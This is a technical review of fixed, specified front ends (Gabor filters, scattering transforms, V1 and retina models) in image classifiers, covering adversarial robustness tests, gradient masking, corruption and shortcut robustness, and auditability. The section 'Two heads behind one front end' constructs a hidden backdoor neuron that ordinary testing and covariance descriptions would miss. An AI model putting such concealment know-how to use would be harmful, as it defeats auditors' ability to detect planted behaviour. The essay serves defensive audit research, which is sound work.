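In an adversarial attack, someone who knows a network's weights calculates how to alter an image's pixels so that the network misclassifies it, usually with changes too small for a person to notice. Corruptions such as blur, snow or heavy JPEG compression can also cause mistakes, though they aren't designed to fool a particular network. A network trained on photographs may also fail on sketches of the same objects. Fixed filters might help with each of these problems, but the evidence differs between them.

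### How sensitivity passes through two stages

A function $F$ has Lipschitz constant $K_F$ if its outputs for two inputs are never more than $K_F$ times as far apart as the inputs. The scattering transform has a constant of at most 1, because it never expands distances. For a single linear filter, the smallest valid constant is the peak of its frequency response, which a designer can calculate before training. If the head $H$ has constant $K_H$, the complete network satisfies

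$$\|H(F(x))-H(F(y))\|\le K_HK_F\,\|x-y\|$$

Suppose an attacker may change each value of a 32×32 colour image by up to 8/255 of the full brightness range, a common test strength. The image has 3,072 values, so the attacker can move it a Euclidean distance of up to $(8/255)\sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.74. If the front end has Lipschitz constant 1, its features also move by at most 1.74.

Suppose the head turns these features into one number, the lead of the winning class over the runner-up, and has a constant of 20. The attack could change the lead by as much as 35. If the lead was 3, the bound doesn't rule out a different label. It guarantees the label only for distances below 3/20, or 0.15, about 0.7/255 per value if the attacker spreads the change evenly.

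Halving the front end's constant would double the guaranteed distance if the head stayed the same. But training can change the head, and if the head doubles the front end's halved outputs, the complete network is the same as before. The product of the two constants is also only an upper limit on the network's constant, since the head may be most sensitive to changes that the front end suppresses. A small constant in the front end is therefore a reason to test the network for robustness, but it doesn't prove that the network is robust.

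### Gabor layers with a Lipschitz penalty

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues derived a Lipschitz constant for Gabor filters in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* and used it during training. They write the window as $e^{-\sigma^2(x'^2+\gamma^2y'^2)}$, so a larger $\sigma$ makes it narrower, the opposite of the earlier formula. Their constant is

$$L=\left(1+|X'|e^{-\sigma^2m_*^2}\right)\left(1+|Y'|e^{-\sigma^2\gamma^2n_*^2}\right)$$

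Here $|X'|$ and $|Y'|$ are the numbers of non-zero coordinates across and along the stripes, and $m_*$ and $n_*$ are the coordinates closest to zero in each direction. For an unrotated 5×5 kernel with a round window and $\sigma=0.5$, the formula gives 16.9. If the stripes repeat every four pixels and a bright stripe is at the centre, the true peak response is about 5.7, so the constant is valid but loose.

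The penalty subtracts $\beta\sum_i\sigma_i^2$ from the training error, which rewards narrow windows, and a second version caps this reward. At $\sigma=2$, the constant for the example kernel falls to 1.15, but almost all of the kernel's weight is then in the central pixel, so it passes the image through nearly unchanged instead of detecting stripes. A strong enough penalty therefore removes the property that made the filter easy to describe. The penalty also doesn't limit each filter's learned scale factor or the learned channel mixing after the filters, and either could restore the lost sensitivity.

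Pérez and colleagues replaced the first layer of LeNet (a small early CNN), AlexNet and a wide ResNet, and the first three layers of VGG-16. They attacked each network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that raises the network's error and pulls them back if they exceed the allowed change. They ran 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. The table gives the percentage of test images still classified correctly with an allowed change of 8/255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

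| Dataset and network | Ordinary | Gabor | Gabor with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 23.6 | 30.1 | 30.7 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 18.5 | 25.8 | 26.6 |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 4.8 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| SVHN, wide ResNet | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The Gabor constraint accounts for most of the gain in these tests, and the penalty adds less than a point. The penalty mattered more on MNIST, where the images were changed by much more, up to 0.2 of the brightness range. LeNet's accuracy there was 4.4% with ordinary filters, 7.9% with Gabor filters and 22.7% with the penalty. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.5 points in most cases, but VGG-16 lost 3.1 points on CIFAR-100.

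The usual defence is adversarial training, which teaches the network to classify training images altered by attacks during training. This raised the ordinary VGG-16 to 42.0% on CIFAR-10, well above the Gabor network without it. Combining it with Gabor filters and the penalty gave 44.0%. On CIFAR-100, the combination gained only 0.9 points over adversarial training alone.

Some of the results suggest that the attack missed many changes that would have fooled the network. When Pérez and colleagues doubled the limit from 8/255 to 16/255, the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 4.8% to 5.4%. A perfect attack would never do worse with a larger limit, because every change allowed before is still allowed. Adversarial training also made no apparent difference to the ordinary VGG-16, which scored 18.5% on CIFAR-100 with or without it. Su and Kempe (2023) note in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys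 at Adversarial Robustness* that most CNNs' accuracy falls to zero at 8/255.

A network can look robust because its gradients don't lead an attacker to the input changes that would fool it, a problem called gradient masking. Pérez and colleagues relied on PGD, which follows gradients, so their results show that Gabor networks were harder to fool with that attack, but not that fewer changes could fool them.

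### VOneNets: Gabor filters with noise

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) observed that CNNs whose features better matched recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) of monkeys also resisted adversarial attacks better. They therefore built VOneNets, which place a fixed model of V1, the VOneBlock, in front of an ordinary CNN.

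The block has 512 channels, and its Gabor filters follow the distributions of orientation, stripe width and size that physiologists measured in monkeys. Half of the channels imitate simple cells by applying a ReLU to a filter's response. The other half imitate complex cells. *Perception of visual noise patterns depends on correlations produced in V1* (2026) explains that these channels square the responses of two filters a quarter of a cycle apart and add the squares, which gives the square of the modulus used in the scattering transform.

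The block then adds random noise, because a real neuron's response varies each time an animal sees the same image. In V1 the variance is roughly equal to the average response, so the noise depends on the activation $z$:

$$z\;\rightarrow\;z+\frac1a\,\mathcal N(0,\,|az+b|)$$

The second argument of $\mathcal N$ is the variance. In the settings that Su and Kempe took from the published code, $a$ is 0.35 and $b$ is 0.07. An activation of 1 then receives noise with a standard deviation of about 1.85, so the noise is larger than the signal in a single channel. The head has to combine many channels to recover the image's content.

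The DiCarlo Lab, which published the code, reports that VOneNets keep high ImageNet accuracy and beat the base CNNs by 18% and the best competing methods by 3% on a benchmark combining attacks and corruptions. According to Su and Kempe, however, the comparison with adversarial training looked favourable because the attacks had only 1/16 of the standard strength. An attack that weak can change each pixel value by half a step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

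### A re-test at standard strength

Su and Kempe tested the VOneBlock on CIFAR-10 at the full 8/255. They replaced the first layer of a small three-layer CNN with the VOneBlock, and compared it with a scattering transform in the same position. They attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that researchers usually consider a stricter test. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs except in the last row. The numbers after "Gaussian" give the standard deviation of noise that doesn't depend on the activation.

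| Front end | Noise | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock | None | 64.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| VOneBlock | V1-like | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| Fixed random filters | V1-like | 68.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 |
| Scattering | None | 76.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scattering | Gaussian, 0.1 | 56.3 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
| Scattering | Gaussian, 0.2 | 46.1 | 24.8 | 39.9 |
| Scattering | Gaussian, 0.35 | 36.0 | 23.0 | 33.5 |
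| Ordinary CNN, adversarially trained | None | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

The noise-free scattering network had the highest accuracy on unaltered images but almost none under attack. Its front end cannot expand distances, so the head must have amplified the small changes that reached it. The product of Lipschitz constants allows for such amplification, which occurred even though the head had only two convolutional layers and a linear classifier.

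The complete VOneBlock kept 9.5% accuracy under PGD, which is better than the version without noise but below the 10% that a program giving the same answer for every image would score under any attack. V1-like noise did almost nothing under PGD when combined with random filters, and replacing it with Gaussian noise in the VOneBlock removed the block's small advantage. The VOneBlock's filters and V1-like noise therefore seem to work together.

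Scattering with Gaussian noise did much better under PGD, but even the mildest noise lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 20 points, to slightly below that of the adversarially trained CNN. The CNN was still 10.8 points better under PGD.

The re-test may be somewhat unfair to the VOneBlock, because Su and Kempe report using its default settings, whereas later studies adjusted the assumed field of view to suit small images. Their small CNN also scored far below the best CIFAR-10 networks. These limits do not affect the finding about scattering, because one network with a non-expansive front end and no robustness is enough to show that such a front end does not guarantee robustness.

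### Why the noisy networks did better on the harder test

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if the network withstands every attack in the collection, so accuracy should normally be lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The adversarially trained CNN fits this pattern, with 26.2% under AutoAttack and 31.5% under PGD. Every noisy network in the table shows the opposite pattern, including the VOneBlock, which scores 27.6% under AutoAttack but only 9.5% under PGD.

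The attacker's task is different when a network adds noise. A change that works for one random draw $\xi$ may fail for the next, so the attacker should look for a change $\delta$ that raises the average error over all draws:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb E_\xi\big[L(f(x+\delta,\xi),y)\big]$$

Because a gradient from one draw can point in a poor direction, Su and Kempe averaged ten gradients at each PGD step, which reduces the random error in the direction by a factor of about 3. They also used the version of AutoAttack designed for randomized networks, which also averages gradients. They don't explain the reversed scores.

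One possible cause is the attack's stopping rule. Suppose the attack stops as soon as the network misclassifies the changed image once. If the network misclassifies that image in 10% of noise draws, it has an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 20 tries. When the image is tested again with fresh noise, the network classifies it correctly 90% of the time. Because the attack stopped too early, the resulting score overstates the network's robustness. Noise can also cause attacks to choose the wrong step size if they adjust it according to whether the last step raised the error.

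Apart from sampling error, a network's accuracy under an attack is an upper limit on its accuracy under the worst allowed changes, so the lower of the two scores is the better estimate. On the lower scores, adversarial training is ahead with 26.2%, followed by the best noisy scattering network in the table with 24.8% and the VOneBlock with 9.5%. AutoAttack alone would have ranked both noisy designs above adversarial training.

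Even the lower scores may overstate the noisy networks' robustness. An evaluator could average more gradients until the score stops falling, then test each changed image against many new draws of the noise. Su and Kempe report PGD results with only ten gradients per step, so their experiment doesn't show where the noisy scattering network's score would level off.

### Corruptions and the choice of filters

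Results for ordinary corruptions are more consistent, though the gains are modest. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, tested the VOneBlock's filters and nonlinearities without its noise. One version drew its Gabor parameters from the monkey measurements, and the other drew them uniformly from the same range. They trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet with each version as its front end, then tested it on 15 types of corruption at five strengths.

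The monkey-based version averaged 23.9% accuracy on the corrupted images, compared with 22.1% for the ordinary ResNet-18 and 21.8% for the uniform version. It beat the uniform version on all 15 types of corruption. The improvement therefore depended on how the Gabor filters' parameters were distributed. On unaltered images, the monkey-based version was about one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary network.

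Barbulescu and colleagues traced the difference to which filters most influenced the head. The uniform bank includes small filters for very fine stripes, which respond strongly. The monkey-based bank has almost none, so the head relies more on filters for somewhat wider stripes. But the paper's title claims more than one comparison can establish. The experiment doesn't show whether a similar distribution chosen from image statistics, without monkey data, would work as well.

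Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added a fixed model of the retina and of the brain region that relays its signals to V1. For light adaptation, the model subtracts the average brightness of the surrounding area from each pixel and divides the result by that average. The next filters subtract a wide blur from a narrow one, so they respond to spots that differ from their surroundings. The model also divides one of its four channels by that channel's local contrast. The table gives accuracy in percent on Tiny ImageNet, with the corruption results averaged over the same 15 types.

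| Fixed front end | ResNet-18, unaltered | ResNet-18, corrupted | VGG-16, unaltered | VGG-16, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 22.0 | 45.1 | 16.8 |
| VOneBlock without noise | 57.4 | 24.3 | 43.1 | 17.3 |
| Retina model | 57.6 | 24.7 | 43.7 | 19.1 |
| Both | 55.7 | 26.0 | 43.6 | 20.4 |

The two fixed stages together raised accuracy by about four points on corrupted images and lowered it by about two on unaltered ones. The VOneBlock alone helped VGG-16 very little, so its value depends on the head. The combined gains are about 18% and 21% relative to the ordinary networks, but these percentages are large because the starting accuracies are so low. Even with both stages, ResNet-18 misclassified about three-quarters of the corrupted images.

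These gains do not come from a small Lipschitz constant. Light adaptation divides by the local average brightness, so doubling the light leaves the features unchanged. But in a dark area where that average is 0.1, the division magnifies a small change to one pixel about ten times. A front end can therefore be insensitive to a familiar kind of variation and still amplify changes chosen by an attacker.

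Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, extended the design to ImageNet with a ResNet-50 head and restored the noise. Their robustness score averages accuracy over corruptions, attacks, and drawn or stylized versions of ImageNet pictures. The combined front end improved this score by 9.3% over the ordinary network. Adding the front end to PRIME, a training method that alters images in many random ways, improved the score by a further 6.2%, so the two methods are at least partly complementary.

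This is a better test than the original VOneNet comparison because it checks for gradient masking and includes attacks of up to 16/255. But the overall score combines results for attacks from 1/1020 to 16/255 with results for corruptions and drawings, so that score alone cannot show how much robustness the front end adds at the standard attack strength.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar image styles

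A network can also fail because it learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training images but has nothing to do with the object. In *Adding biological constraints to CNNs makes image classification more human-like and robust*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2019) deliberately created such shortcuts by adding class-specific noise to CIFAR-10 images or changing one pixel whose position and brightness depended on the class. They then tested the networks on images with the correct class's cue, another class's cue or no cue.

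VGG-16 and a 101-layer ResNet were almost perfectly accurate with the right cue, but mostly close to chance without any cue. One informative pixel among 50,176 was enough to make the networks largely ignore the object. Standard methods for reducing overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout, did not help.

Malhotra and colleagues then replaced VGG-16's first layer with 64 fixed Gabor filters of 31×31 pixels. Accuracy became roughly the same whether the cue was right, wrong or absent, although some dependence on one type of noise remained. Overall accuracy was lower than a standard CNN's. A single pixel contributes little to the response of a large filter, so the head receives a much weaker version of the shortcut and is more likely to learn to use the object's shape.

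The result held across stripe widths of 3 to 8 pixels and several window sizes. Malhotra and colleagues concluded that the form of the filters matters more than their exact parameters. Barbulescu and colleagues found that the parameters did matter for robustness to corruptions. The two results are compatible because many different filters can weaken a single-pixel cue. In the shortcut experiment, the ordinary networks received images enlarged to 224×224 pixels, while the Gabor network received them at 32×32, so some of the difference could come from image size.

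The same group later reported, in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation* (Evans, Malhotra and Bowers, 2021), that networks with fixed biological filters, particularly Gabor banks, tolerated noise better than networks trained end to end. They were also about 20 to 35% more accurate on new test sets of images unlike the training data. This is consistent with the loss of accuracy in the 2019 study, because a network that can't use a shortcut will do worse than one that can when the test images contain it, and better when they don't.

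*Making neural networks more neural* (Freeman, 2026) summarises a 2026 study in which Kang, Baek and Paik replaced AlexNet's first layer with fixed Gabor filters. They used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. After training on photographs alone, the network recognised sketches well, whereas conventional networks did poorly. Gabor filters that changed during training and other types of fixed filter both did worse than the fixed Gabor filters.

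Kang and colleagues found that about six dimensions captured most of the variation in the Gabor layer's output, compared with about nine in a conventional first layer. They argue that the simpler representation leaves less room to overfit the training style. Their network also seemed to rely more on shape than texture. It lost less accuracy than the conventional network when images were filtered to emphasise edges, and more when image pieces were shuffled. Freeman considers shuffling a weak test of texture and suggests using materials such as bark, fur and cloth instead.

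## What a specified front end lets an auditor conclude

Tests on corrupted photographs and sketches measure a network's behaviour only on the images tested. An auditor, who must judge whether a trained network is fit for use, also needs conclusions about untested images. For example, a hospital might want assurance that a classifier of skin photographs never bases its answer on a sticker beside the lesion. An auditor who knows exactly what the front end does can draw some of these conclusions. How many depends on what the front end discards and how much of the head the auditor can read.

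### How much of the network remains learned

The first layer of ResNet-18 has 64 kernels of 7×7 pixels in three colour channels, or 9,408 weights. The whole network has about 11.7 million, so fixing that layer specifies 0.08% of them. Oyallon and colleagues' ResNet-10 hybrid replaces several layers with a scattering transform, but it still has more learned weights than ResNet-18.

| Part of the network | ResNet-18 | Scattering + ResNet-10 |
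|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.01M | Fixed |
| Stages with 64 and 128 channels | 0.67M | Fixed |
| Convolution that takes in the scattering channels | – | 1.50M |
| Stage with 256 channels | 2.10M | 2.36M |
| Stage with 512 channels | 8.39M | 8.39M |
| Classifier | 0.51M | 0.51M |
| Total | 11.7M | 12.8M |

The layers that the scattering transform replaces hold only 5.8% of ResNet-18's weights. The hybrid needs 1.5 million new weights to combine the 651 scattering channels, more than twice as many as the transform removes. This count assumes standard ResNet blocks and a 3×3 kernel in the convolution that receives the scattering channels, and its totals agree with the published ones.

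Weight counts are a crude measure of how hard a network is to explain. A linear classifier with a million weights is easier to analyse than a ten-layer network with a thousand, because each of its weights has a constant effect on one class score. The hybrid also has ten learned layers instead of 18, so an auditor has fewer nonlinear steps to follow. Zhang and colleagues point out that every step of any trained network's computation is already mathematically specified. The difficulty is understanding how the learned parameters produce a decision. The hybrid's front end has what they call specific algorithmic interpretability, but the 12.8 million weights after it do not.

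### When two images must get the same answer

Let $F$ be the front end and $H$ the head. If two images $x$ and $y$ have exactly the same front-end output, the network must give them the same answer:

$$F(x)=F(y)\;\Rightarrow\;H(F(x))=H(F(y))$$

If the front end $F$ gives the same output for two images, the network gives both images the same answer. An auditor can conclude nothing stronger from the front end alone. This conclusion holds for every head that training could produce, including one that someone has tampered with. It requires all information to pass through $F$, which isn't true of Minskiy and Bober's networks because some of their learned filters act directly on the pixels. If the network adds random noise after the filters, as VOneNets do, each answer is equally probable for both images, but any single pair of answers can differ.

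Suppose a fixed bank repeats the same Gabor patterns in the red, green and blue channels, so that it filters only their sum. A red sticker with values (200, 50, 50) and a green one with values (50, 200, 50) both sum to 300. Swapping one for the other changes none of the filter outputs, so no head behind this bank can distinguish the two colours. The head can still detect the sticker's edge if the skin around it has a different sum, so the auditor can't conclude that the network ignores stickers.

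Such guarantees reduce accuracy when the discarded information is useful. Rivas and Rai's frozen bank of this type lost 5.6 points on CIFAR-100, where colour helps distinguish the classes.

The scattering transform discards information in a less obvious way. At $J=3$, its first-order version reduces the 150,528 numbers in an image to 58,800. Any continuous function that does this must give some different images the same output, but this doesn't show which images they are or whether a person could tell them apart. The reconstruction test by Oyallon and colleagues is more useful in practice, because it produced visibly different images with almost the same coefficients for the full transform at $J=5$ and 6. Since the coefficients aren't exactly equal, an auditor can conclude only that the network responds similarly to these images, and even that requires a bound on how much the head can magnify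 a small difference.

Oyallon and colleagues used smaller windows in their classifiers, but these preserve so much detail that an auditor can rule out little. In the extreme case, $F$ gives every image a different output and so has an inverse. Any rule $g$ for labelling images can then be implemented by the head $H(z)=g(F^{-1}(z))$, so even perfect knowledge of the front end would not let an auditor exclude any rule. A front end that preserves enough detail for high accuracy comes close to this case, because supporting many guarantees requires discarding information that a classifier could use.

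Restricting the head can exclude rules that the front end permits. Zarka and colleagues construct a two-class problem and prove that every two-layer network whose hidden neurons have no learned offsets has an error of at least 25% on it, however many neurons the network has. For a plain ReLU, this is because multiplying all input values by a positive number $\alpha$ also multiplies the ReLU outputs by $\alpha$. The final score is then $\alpha s+b$, where $s$ and $b$ don't depend on $\alpha$, so it can change sign at most once as $\alpha$ grows. An auditor can therefore conclude, without inspecting the weights, that the network can't give one answer at medium contrast and the other at both low and high contrast.

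The theorem does not extend to the deep network that Zarka and colleagues trained on ImageNet, but they did restrict part of that network's learned mixing. An extra training step keeps the singular values of each learned expansion matrix between 0.99 and 1.01, so the expansion changes the distance between two inputs by at most about 1%. An auditor can verify this quickly from the weights, but cannot learn from it which combinations of channels the matrix selects or how the classifier uses them.

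### Reading the first learned layer

The known channels also make the next layer easier to interpret. In the local encoder of Oyallon and colleagues, the first learned layer mixes 1,251 scattering channels into 1,024 new ones without combining neighbouring positions. An analyst therefore only has to study how the layer weights channels whose colour, scales and orientations are known.

Oyallon and colleagues used this to study how the layer responds to rotation. If a small patch of the image rotates, its order-1 responses move to the channels for the new orientations. At order 2, both orientations in a channel's label change by the same angle, so their difference stays the same. The layer can therefore become insensitive to rotation by giving similar weights to neighbouring orientations.

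To measure this, they took a Fourier transform of the weights along the orientation axis. For order 1, they added up the energy at each angular frequency $\omega$ over all output channels $k$, colours $c$ and scales $j_1$:

$$\Omega_1(\omega)=\sum_{k,c,j_1}\big|\hat F_1(k,c,j_1,\omega)\big|^2$$

Here $\hat F_1$ is the transform of the layer's weights. If an output channel gives equal weight to all eight orientations, all of its energy is at frequency zero, and turning a pattern from one orientation to another does not change the output. If the channel uses only one orientation, its energy is spread equally over all eight frequencies.

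The measured energy was concentrated at low frequencies for both order 1 and order 2, which means that the weights change gradually with orientation and a small rotation has a small effect. Oyallon and colleagues conclude that the layer explicitly builds an invariant to local rotations, but full invariance would require all the energy to be at frequency zero. For example, the weights $1+0.2\cos2\theta$ have 98% of their energy at frequency zero, but the response to a striped pattern still varies between 0.8 and 1.2 as the pattern turns. The measured energy is also summed over 1,024 output channels, so a few channels could respond to only one orientation without much effect on the total.

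Oyallon and colleagues then tested whether angular frequencies describe the layer compactly. They set the smallest 80% of the Fourier coefficients to zero without retraining the network, and both top-1 and top-5 accuracy on ImageNet fell by about two points. The remaining fifth preserves most of the layer's function but still averages about 250 coefficients per output channel. Because they selected coefficients by size, regardless of frequency, the result does not show that the low frequencies alone are sufficient. They also report no matching test in which they removed the smallest 80% of the original weights, which might have done equally little harm.

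This method depends on the orientation labels and stops working after one layer. Each of that layer's 1,024 outputs mixes many scales and orientations and then passes through a ReLU, and the outputs have no natural order. The next layer therefore has no orientation axis along which to take a Fourier transform. Oyallon and colleagues describe the analysis as a promising direction for understanding the next two layers. Even if it succeeded there, the fully connected layers would still be unexplained, and they are probably far larger than the analysed layer, which has about 1.3 million weights.

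### Describing channel weights through their covariance

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, tried to describe the learned weights in deeper layers without labelling individual channels. They mainly studied networks with fixed wavelets and learned 1×1 mixing at every layer, based on the architecture from *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*. Each neuron in a mixing layer has one weight for every input channel. They treat these lists of weights as random draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero:

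$$W_j=G_j\,\hat C_j^{1/2}$$

Here $W_j$ contains the weights of layer $j$, $G_j$ contains independent standard normal numbers, and $\hat C_j$ is the covariance, which measures how weights tend to rise and fall together across the layer's neurons. If the description is accurate, the covariance contains what the layer has learned, and the individual neurons are interchangeable samples.

Suppose a layer has two input channels, one for vertical stripes and one for horizontal. Each channel's weights have a variance of 1 across the neurons, and the two sets of weights have a correlation of 0.9. The variance is then 1.9 in the direction where both weights are equal and 0.1 in the direction where they are opposite. The layer therefore passes on the total strength of the stripes about 4.4 times as strongly as the difference between the two orientations. An auditor could learn this from the covariance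 without examining individual neurons.

Networks trained from different random starting points represent similar information in different coordinates. Guth and colleagues therefore compute the rotation that best aligns one network's features with another's before comparing covariances or sampling weights. They tested the description by drawing new weights for a seven-layer network from the estimated covariances, aligning each layer with the one before it. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the widest network they tried.

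| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained | 92% |
| Sampled from the covariances | 85% |
| Sampled, with the classifier retrained | 89% |

The sampled network contained none of the original neurons, so its accuracy is good evidence that the covariances hold much of what the network had learned. It still made almost twice as many errors as the trained one. Guth and colleagues note that most classifiers based on fixed, layered image features score below 83% on CIFAR-10, but they cite one with no learned features that reaches 90%, so high accuracy is possible without learned covariances.

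The covariances were also simpler than their size suggests. In a smaller network with three mixing layers, about 30 of the 128 directions in one layer accounted for almost all of the accuracy. In the seven-layer network, Guth and colleagues could estimate the important directions in the early layers quite well from the images alone, by finding the directions in which the previous layer's features varied most. This worked less well in deeper layers, where the class labels had more influence, so the information most relevant to a decision is furthest from the front end.

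Guth and colleagues also followed the weights during training. Training mostly stretched the whole population of neurons along a few directions and left the neurons' relative positions almost unchanged. After undoing the stretching, they could nearly recover the random starting values. In a network of this type, someone who examines one neuron's weights at a time sees mostly the random numbers from which training began.

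The description became less accurate as the networks became narrower, and Guth and colleagues found it inadequate for ImageNet at the widths used in practice. They connect this with reports of individual neurons that specialise in recognisable things, which a single Gaussian distribution would not produce. In ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the last few layers still differed greatly between networks after alignment, even at the largest width they tried. An explanation of those layers in one trained network might therefore not apply to another.

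Fixed wavelets make it possible to describe the learned head more briefly. A single Gaussian distribution can't generate the oriented spatial filters of an ordinary CNN, so Guth and colleagues needed an architecture that learns only the channel mixing. Their method still estimates the covariances from a trained network rather than predicting them. Someone also has to work out what each important direction represents, so the description doesn't yet explain the head's decisions.

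### Two heads behind one front end

Consider two classifiers with the same scattering transform. Network A has an ordinary trained head. Network B has a copy of that head with one extra neuron, which adds to the score of class $c$ when the features match a hidden pattern:

$$s_c^B=s_c^A+M\,\operatorname{ReLU}(t\cdot z-b)$$

Here $z$ is the list of features before the final classifier, $t$ is the pattern, $b$ is a threshold that ordinary images do not reach, and $M$ is a large number. With 512 features, the rule needs 514 numbers, about 0.004% of the weights in the ResNet-10 hybrid. The two networks give identical scores below the threshold, but above it network B can assign class $c$ to an image regardless of what it shows.

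An auditor who inspects only the front end can't distinguish two networks that share it, even if one has an added rule in its later layers. The theorems about stability to shifts and deformations hold equally for both. Ordinary testing may also miss the rule. If it affects one image in 100,000, a random test set of 50,000 images has about a 61% chance of containing no affected image.

A covariance description could also miss the rule. One extra neuron in a layer of 512 contributes only about 1/512 of the layer's average covariance, unless its weights are unusually large. Neurons sampled from that covariance would almost certainly not include one with the same pattern. The sampled network could reproduce most of the original's accuracy but lack the behaviour the auditor most needs to find.

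The front end limits which hidden rules are possible. A head behind the bank that sums the three colours cannot distinguish a red sticker from a green one if their sums are equal. The limit is less clear for the large Gabor filters that Malhotra and colleagues used to weaken single-pixel shortcuts, because one pixel still changes the filter outputs slightly and a head could magnify that change. Their experiment showed that training was less likely to produce a single-pixel rule, but an auditor worried about tampering needs to know whether such a rule could exist.

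No experiment appears to match this comparison exactly, but the random-label tests by Chowers and Weiss are similar. A network trained on random labels has to memorise the label of each training image, yet its first layer had nearly the same frequency profile as a normally trained network's. An auditor could not tell from this profile which network had learned to recognise objects.

Chowers and Weiss also measured how strongly the class labels correlate with individual components of small image patches. On CIFAR-10 and ten classes of ImageNet, the correlations were all close to zero. The first layer partly removes the redundancy between neighbouring pixels. Pixel colours ten positions apart have a correlation above 0.5, which the learned filters reduced to about 0.2 and random filters left almost unchanged. Since this redundancy comes from the images and not their labels, a first layer can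 adapt to it without containing much information about the decision.

Two layers can have the same frequency profile but different filters, so the evidence is incomplete. An auditor who examined the individual filters might find differences between the normal and random-label networks that don't show up in the profile. A fixed front end rules out such differences because both networks use the same filters.

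### Whether learned first layers are already readable

Specifying the first layer in advance adds little if an auditor can already read the first layer of an ordinary CNN. Training often produces Gabor-like filters, and *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* notes that AlexNet's learned filters and trained Gabor filters both resemble older hand-designed banks. When the learned filters are Gabor-like, an auditor can get much the same description from the trained weights as from the designer's formula.

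Learned filters that resemble Gabor functions match them only approximately. In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, the 48 learned filters that best matched Gabor functions had an average correlation of 92.61% with their fits. At that correlation, the formula leaves about 14% of a filter's variance unexplained. An auditor can still calculate a learned filter's exact response from its weights, so for a single linear layer, a specification mainly saves the work of measuring and summarising the filters.

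The identical-output argument also works for learned filters. After training, an auditor can calculate which changes to an image leave the outputs of a linear first layer unchanged. But the auditor has to repeat the calculation whenever someone retrains the network, whereas conclusions about a fixed bank apply to every network that uses it.

A specification saves an auditor much more work when it covers several layers. Oyallon and colleagues note that one can view a scattering transform with scale $J$ as a CNN of depth $J$. Naming the transform's channels is much easier than labelling the neurons in that many learned layers. *Curve Detectors* (2020), a study of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, acknowledges that not every neuron in a network is meaningful. *Zoom In*, which introduces the research project on InceptionV1, says that researchers have "only scratched the surface" of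 understanding a single vision model.

Later work shows both progress and the risk of an incomplete list. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, re-examined five early layers that other researchers had already catalogued. Some neurons there respond to several unrelated patterns, probably because the network represents features as combinations of neurons. Gorton used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations $x$ at one image position as a sum of learned directions:

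$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x)$ is its strength, and training favours sums with few large strengths. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many directions as neurons. One second-layer neuron that the earlier researchers could not categorise separated into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges.

The method also found features among the curve detectors, a group that researchers had already studied closely. The known curve-detecting neurons covered many orientations but left gaps. When Gorton tested the autoencoder's features with artificial curves, some responded to the missing orientations. The network could represent these curves, even though no single neuron detected them. An auditor who relied on the list of neurons might have concluded that the network couldn't represent them.

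The results depend partly on the analyst's settings. One neuron responded to curves in two very different directions, and the autoencoder divided it into a feature for each direction and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the third feature became weaker and the other two stronger. Gorton presents these results as early examples and does not claim to have shown systematically how general they are.

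An auditor doesn't have to discover what each channel of a scattering transform computes, or choose settings for doing so, because the transform's definition specifies it. But the head can represent features as combinations of channels, just as InceptionV1 represents some curves as combinations of neurons. Exact labels for the 651 channels do not identify which combinations matter to the classifier. In the networks of Zarka and colleagues, this problem starts with the learned mixing after the first wavelet layer.

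A specification describes the front end exactly but doesn't cover the head, so someone auditing a hybrid would still need tools like Gorton's sparse autoencoders. These can analyse any layer, including those close to the decision, but their descriptions are approximate. Knowing the front end would let the auditor start with labelled inputs to the head, which may make the first learned layer easier to analyse, as it did for Oyallon and colleagues.

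### Measuring the benefit to auditors

Designers have mostly supported claims of interpretability by showing properties of the network, without testing whether people can use those properties. Oyallon and colleagues analysed one learned layer, and Zhang and colleagues measured how closely trained filters still resembled wavelets. Gaudio and colleagues call their networks with fixed spatial kernels explainable, and list visual explanations, speed, accuracy and robustness to training settings among their results, but no study of people using the explanations. None of the three groups reports an experiment in which knowing the filters helped auditors find more faults or find them faster.

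Such an experiment could use the two-headed example. Researchers would train pairs of networks with similar accuracy, one with a specified front end and one with learned early layers, and plant hidden rules in some of the networks. Auditors would receive the weights and a limited number of test images, then judge whether each network contained a hidden rule. Some of the planted rules should depend on details that the specified front end preserves. The auditors should also judge whether certain other rules are possible at all, including some that depend on details the front end erases.

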